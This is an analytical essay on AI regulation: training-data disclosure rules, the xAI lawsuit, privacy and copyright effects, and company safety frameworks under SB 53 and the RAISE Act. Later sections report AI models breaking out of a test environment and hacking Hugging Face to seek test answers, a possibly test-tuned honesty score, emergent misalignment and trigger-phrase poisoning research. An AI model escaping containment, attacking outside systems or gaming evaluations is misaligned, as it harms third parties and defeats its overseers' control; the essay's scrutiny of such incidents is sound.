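Defenders of disclosure argue that lawmakers need information about AI development to regulate it. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. Their results also weaken some excuses for secrecy. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet they are among the eight of 13 companies that described how they protect their models from theft. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish almost everything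 the team asked for. But IBM spent about $10 million on its model and has less to hide from competitors than the developers of the largest models, who are also the most secretive about their computing power.

Critics reply that companies can disclose information as a substitute for action. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three published tests of how well the safeguards worked, and outsiders could not reproduce those tests. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising test reports, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing.

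The critics' examples show that disclosure can be empty, but showing that it makes companies less likely to act would require comparing what similar developers did with and without a duty to publish. The defenders' case is also incomplete, because companies may not remain willing to publish long enough for lawmakers to build on the practice. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. A legal duty would stop companies from dropping out, but unless it also required test results, they could still publish a list of safeguards without testing them.

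## Rules on training data

In the transparency index, developers disclosed least about what goes into their models. Two laws now require them to describe one of those inputs, the training data. Other laws set a standard the data must meet, or limit what developers may collect and use. A developer can meet a duty to describe its data by writing a document, but must change how it handles the data to comply with a limit on use.

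| Kind of rule | Law | What it asks for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the data | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Public summary of what a general-purpose model was trained on | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models already on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Describe the data | California AB 2013 | Public summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system | 1 January 2026, covering releases since January 2022 |
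| Meet a quality standard | EU AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant and representative data, checked for bias, in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Limit collection and use | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis for using personal data, and no more data than the purpose needs | 25 May 2018 |
| Limit collection and use | Copyright law | Permission to copy a work, or a legal exception such as US fair use | Long in force |

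Article 10 was originally due to apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools in August 2026. The EU has since adopted later dates, which Gao (2026) gives in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What the EU summary covers

The EU summary of training data is meant to help people, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. Developers fill in a three-part template. They identify themselves and the model and give the rough size of the data in the first part, describe the data's sources in the second, and explain how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content in the third.

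The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) limits what developers must disclose. They must name large public datasets and the top 10 per cent of the websites they crawled (copied automatically), ranked by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 sites. No developer has to list individual works, reveal the proportions of different data in the training mix or say much about licensed data.

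The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. It doesn't check whether a particular book or photograph went into the model. Whether the developer collected its data lawfully depends on other laws, so a developer could publish a correct summary of data it had no right to use.

### Before and after enforcement

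For a year, the duty to publish summaries of training data applied, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for ignoring it. That makes the summaries one of the better natural tests of what enforcement adds to a rule.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a search for summaries in January 2026. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and a sparse Microsoft document that resembled the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) presents OpenAI's one-sentence description of GPT-5's training data alongside similar passages from Google and Mistral. All three companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they had broken their own promise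 as well as ignoring a legal duty.

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued to count the public summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the count on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

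Other things changed besides enforcement. Developers released many new models, which brought new duties. The lab had found some summaries only by chance, but it kept searching and learned where to look. OpenAI's summary was linked from a general help page about the AI Act. Public pressure also grew. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied.

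Enforcement is the most plausible reason why the largest developers went from publishing no summaries to publishing many when they did. Better searching cannot explain that change. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rule required. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Shortly before the deadline, Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found no summaries from Anthropic or Mistral that used the template, but the lab had summaries from both by 7 August.

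The number of published summaries doubled between August and December, but coverage did not improve. On 7 August the lab had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models it thought needed one, or 66 per cent. In December it had found them for 80 of 126, or 63 per cent. Microsoft published a quarter of the 80, including some for models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need a summary until August 2027. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models without a summary. IBM, which earned every available point for inputs in the transparency index, accounts for four of the 46 and none of the 80 published summaries.

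### How the lab grades a summary

In its *Methodology*, AI Accountability Lab asks up to 242 questions about each summary, such as whether it names the developer's crawler. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is multiplied by a weight between 1 and 25, so omitting an important fact lowers the result much more than writing a date in the wrong format. The lab uses the answers to give two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). An A+ requires a score of at least 95 per cent, a C+ 60, a C 50 and a D+ 40.

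| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
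| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The lab that graded them objects in particular to hedged wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. That is a fair point about effort, but the grading also favours developers with simpler data, because questions that don't apply to a model are left out of its score. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, and the template has few questions about such data. A company that crawled millions of websites has many more questions to answer, and answering them puts it at greater legal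 risk.

The grades are also weak evidence of accuracy, because the lab assumes that a statement is true unless something in the summary contradicts it, and no outsider audits the data. Summaries show no sign yet of improving. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra received the same two grades as its July summary for GPT-5.2.

### What a novelist can learn from one summary

Suppose a novelist has published sample chapters on her own website and wants to know whether OpenAI used her work. She opens OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

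| Her question | What the summary tells her | What a fully compliant summary would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can I write to? | OpenAI Ireland, at an address in Dublin | The same |
| How much text did the model learn from? | More than 10 trillion tokens | The same |
| Did OpenAI train on users' data? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT | Yes or no, with a short description |
| Did it crawl my website? | Nothing, since it names no crawled sites | Yes, if hers is in the top 10 per cent by content taken |
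| Did it train on my novel? | Nothing | Nothing |

The template's top band starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000 of them, so 10 trillion would fill more than 75 million such novels. Maynard notes that GPT-5.5 is in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

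By 7 August no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab scored this part of OpenAI's summary at 24 out of 100 for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which edition they used. Common Crawl publishes dated editions, so a site owner who knew the edition could check whether it included her pages. Some developers also didn't name their crawler, which she would need to know to block it.

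Even a perfect summary would probably not help the novelist, because a personal website is unlikely to be among the largest sources. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular site, but answering is voluntary.

### The regulator's response

The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, restrict access to them and fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers.

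Training data does not seem to have been the priority. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) links the requests to two incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Dublin lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is also investigating the summaries. No fine or order over a summary appears to have followed by early December.

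If this continues, developers will learn that a vague summary is enough. The first enforcement decision could improve the summaries more than the start date did, because it would show how much detail the AI Office considers "sufficient".

### California's version and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 asks for a "high-level summary" on twelve topics. A developer must describe:

- the sources or owners of its datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
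- how many data points there are, and of what types;
- whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- how the developer cleaned or processed it, when it was collected and when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

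The act contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

Companies have described their training data in broad terms. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, partners' data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and states that it began collecting around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, names similar categories. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the formatting that Anthropic had a chatbot write its disclosure, and that developers are not taking the law seriously. The vagueness of the disclosures is the more serious complaint, since a chatbot can write an accurate disclosure.

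xAI sued California in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes its complaint as saying that datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

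California replies that these are ordinary product facts that help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It also argues that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state and asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

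In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Brittain, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in force.

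xAI has a reasonable point about secrecy in general, because a carefully chosen dataset can give a developer an advantage. It is a weaker objection to this law, given how little the published disclosures reveal. But California's defence has a cost. The more the state stresses that it wants only generalities, the harder it will be to demand more from a company that supplies nothing else. xAI has meanwhile published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, on a template that asks for more detail than California does.

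### A quality standard that nobody has had to meet

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Under certain conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct these biases.

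Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, shows why the data-quality requirements in Article 10 are not enough without the duty to look for bias. Suppose it trained its model on ten years of employers' decisions, and those employers had often rejected people with career gaps. The records could be complete, accurate and representative of past applicants, and the model would still learn to mark down career gaps. With more representative data, it would only learn the old preference more reliably. The duty to look for bias might lead Larkfield to compare results for men and women, find the ratio of 0.70 and remove the penalty.

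Article 10 sets no threshold for "sufficiently representative", so developers need technical standards to know what is enough, and those standards are late. The act covers systems already on the market at the start date only if the developer later changes their design significantly, which gives companies a reason to release early and change little. Because the start date was postponed, there is no evidence yet on whether the article improves training data.

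### Privacy law and what firms store

The best evidence that a data rule changed practice comes from privacy law. The GDPR restricts how organisations collect, keep and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States, before and after the law took effect. EU companies stored 26 per cent less data than they otherwise would have, and did 15 per cent less processing. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

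These figures measure what companies did on their servers, which is much stronger evidence than a count of privacy policies. Storing less was one of the cheaper ways to comply, since every set of personal data a company keeps brings duties and risks. But the study covers businesses in general, in a period before most of them used generative AI, and it cannot show whether they deleted the data most likely to harm people. A company that discarded useful records may also have made its products worse.

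Privacy law has affected AI training too. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. It began about a year later, with a form that let people opt out. X agreed in 2024 to stop using some Europeans' posts to train Grok after the same regulator took it to court. In both cases, a regulator with legal power intervened while the company could still change its plans.

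### The Anthropic book settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company for copying books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files.

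Anthropic changed its practice mostly before the authors sued in August 2024. Early that year it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. Court records show that Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, so the threat of copyright law probably contributed to the change. The later settlement made the company give up its pirated copies but did not require it to retrain or withdraw any model.

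The price may matter more to other developers. A used book costs a few dollars, so a company that expects to pay $3,000 for a pirated one has a strong reason to buy used copies. This would change where developers get books but not whether they train on them, and most authors would earn little from one second-hand sale.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether other developers have changed their sources. Anthropic's notice on model training mentions "physical texts" among the third-party data it may use, without naming any. The Dublin lab found in August that no EU summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. The authors learned about the pirated library in detail because a court could compel Anthropic to hand over its internal records. A good public summary would have given them a starting point much earlier, which may be the most practical use of rules that require developers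 to describe their data.

### Why documented data does not make a safe model

Nobody can reliably predict from a dataset what a model will learn. A model could therefore be dangerous even if its developer documented every file it used, had the right to use all of them, and let anyone inspect them.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed only the users' requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. Describing both datasets as "6,000 examples of insecure code" would be accurate but would leave out this difference.

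Small amounts of data can also matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number stayed about the same as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A list of the largest websites in a dataset would not reveal 250 malicious documents.

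Supporters of disclosure can answer that some safety measures act on the data itself. CAIDP, which backs the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material is probably the best safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses its data. There is good evidence that removal can work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject, kept their other abilities, and resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a developer that filters its data also has to test what the finished model can do with search tools and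 documents.

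## Safety frameworks that companies write and the law enforces

Someone has to test a finished model, whatever data went into it, and decide how to respond to the results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave both jobs to the developer. They require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and let the state fine a company that violates its own framework.

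### What the laws require

Both laws target catastrophic risk from frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

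A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain in its framework how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and the risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

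The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics as California's law but adds a requirement that companies describe them "in detail". Neither law sets the thresholds or specifies when a company must hold a model back.

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a partly similar design. Signatories must cover four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so the regulator can read details that the public versions leave out.

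| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes serious risk |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
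| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | AI Office |

Lawmakers weakened both state laws at a late stage. SB 53's final amendments cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act had set fines of $10 million and $30 million before the state amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026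 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert). The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so the evidence on how state law works in practice comes from California.

### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

A developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework. The first is "We will not release a model that scores above 60 on our cyberattack test until outside experts have confirmed its safeguards." The second is "We will apply safeguards that we judge appropriate to a model's abilities." A year later, its new model scores 64, the experts need six weeks, and a competitor is about to launch. Releasing the model immediately would pose the same danger to the public whichever sentence the developer had chosen. The release would probably comply with the second sentence but would break the first, and anyone could prove the breach by comparing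 the framework with the test results.

In the earlier inequality, p, the chance that someone finds and proves the fault, is close to 1 with the precise sentence and near zero with the vague one. A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for what a company must promise therefore rewards cautious drafting.

A $1 million fine hardly matters to a company the size of Anthropic. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company was nearing $20 billion a year in revenue, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in under half an hour. If a six-week delay cost it 1 per cent of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $23 million. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits after a proven breach could cost far more than the fine, but a company can reduce these risks by promising less. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent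 of revenue would be about $600 million, which is enough to change the company's decision.

xAI's experience shows what can happen to a company that makes a precise promise. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. No state law yet required it to follow its framework, but critics could see the conflict at once because xAI had published a number. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That may mean that xAI had made its models more honest, or that it had tuned this one to the test.

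Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and is a party to the disputes with OpenAI described below.

### How specific the promises are

Companies were making safety promises well before any state required them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

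A company that protects its weights but does not publish how would also score zero, so these figures measure evidence of good conduct more than the conduct itself. They are still a useful baseline for SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. If the law works as a disclosure rule, scores on weight security should rise first.

The safety frameworks that followed the 2024 Seoul summit were also thin. Researchers scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

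The researchers acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one competitor had therefore already written much of the missing detail. The low scores also show that companies wrote vaguely before the state laws took effect, so those laws cannot be the original cause of the vagueness.

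The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent grades. Seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Grade for its safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
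| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is reasonable evidence that the laws led companies to publish more. But the institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Mistral received an F although it had signed the EU Code, whose duties the AI Office could not enforce until August.

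These grades are the opinions of experts who are not neutral about regulation. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one panel member founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The ranking of the leading companies is probably more reliable than the letter grades, since Anthropic also came first in the study of twelve frameworks.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known example of a precise promise. It committed the company to put specified safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a certain level of ability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

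Two people at Anthropic explained why. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because admitting otherwise could force the company to slow down when its competitors would not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

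Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. A threshold that triggers a ruinous pause gives a company a motive to underrate its models' dangers, and an honest danger rating may be more useful than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But any rule that seriously burdens a company creates the same motive, so the argument would also justify abandoning most of the promises that could change what a company releases. It supports a law that binds every competitor more than it supports letting each company set its own terms.

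SB 53 could not prevent the change, because it lets a company weaken its framework as long as the company publishes and explains the weaker version. For legal compliance, Anthropic also offered a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published this framework just before the law took effect, and Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic thus kept its detailed promises in a voluntary policy and put vague ones in the enforceable document, as the law gives companies an incentive to do.

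The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause, and that some companies made such pledges depend on what competitors do. Competition seems a more likely cause of this broader retreat than California's SB 53. Anthropic's separate compliance document is better evidence of the law's influence, because the company wrote it to satisfy the law.

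### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, the first release to get that rating. A model at this level removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the warning threshold on all three of the company's cyber tests. The company wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

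The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the necessary safeguards. It read OpenAI's framework as requiring any model rated High to have protections against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. On that reading, releasing the model without these protections would have violated the framework and therefore SB 53.

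OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that critics had misread it. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company relied on indirect tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

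The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. OpenAI had put its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the new model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, thought the original text wasn't ambiguous.

The two sides therefore disagree about what the rule meant and what the model could do. OpenAI has a strong position on the model's abilities, because only it can run every test it likes, but a weaker one on the rule's meaning. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the rule, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would be a better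 defense of its statements about the safeguards than of its decision to release the model without them.

Only the attorney general can bring such a case. In February the office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan said the dispute could become the first test of SB 53. Until a court or the attorney general resolves the question, companies can interpret their own wording.

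Google and the Midas Project had a similar disagreement that month over when a model counts as new. Google had promised in its framework to run fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 requires a report for any "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial.

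### OpenAI's second framework and the missing ratings

In May 2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document now binds OpenAI under SB 53 and is also its public summary for the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own policy. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires, which is a legitimate reason to keep the two documents separate.

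The separation also has legal consequences. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "Critical" rating means OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework describes its top cyber tier in almost the same words but contains no equivalent promise to halt. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, and it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The new framework doesn't link particular tiers to particular safeguards, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to start.

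Critics could still check OpenAI against its new framework, which defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as further violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the Preparedness Framework ratings it did publish.

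That reply is fairly convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, since OpenAI assessed both and neither the law nor the framework expressly requires it to publish a tier number. It is less convincing for loss of control. SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments a company makes under its framework, and it names a model escaping control as one of those catastrophes. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI may have made one without publishing it, but either way the published results omit a risk category that the legal framework added.

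### A pause after a break-in

The best evidence that a framework can change a company's behaviour comes from OpenAI's voluntary framework, after an incident that embarrassed the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

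Outside experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level, but Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, explains why this was debatable. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI would not say whether the models qualified. The models had reportedly worked alone for days during this incident. That would make the February argument about autonomy hard to use again, but it does not prove anything about GPT-5.3-Codex.

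Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

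This is a change in development practice, and it roughly follows what the Preparedness Framework prescribes, although pausing "some" work is less than halting development. But the hack had drawn worldwide attention, and any company might have tightened its security after that, even without a framework. The threshold probably had more influence on how the company responded than on whether it responded.

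### Incidents outside the law

The Hugging Face attack was the kind of event that most people would expect an AI incident law to cover. Yet the state said that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes. The act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
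- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth kind comes closest, because the exercise tested hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an escape. But breaking out through a software flaw isn't obviously deception. The EU Code's wording may fit better, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if nobody is injured.

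Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days, and that these did not trigger California's SB 53 either. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing. The company wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

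Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors who cannot afford the monitoring, but that they might also be necessary. For now, SB 53's fines apply only to developers above the $500 million threshold, which limits the harm to smaller competitors. That harm would become a more serious concern if the state extended the fines to smaller companies.

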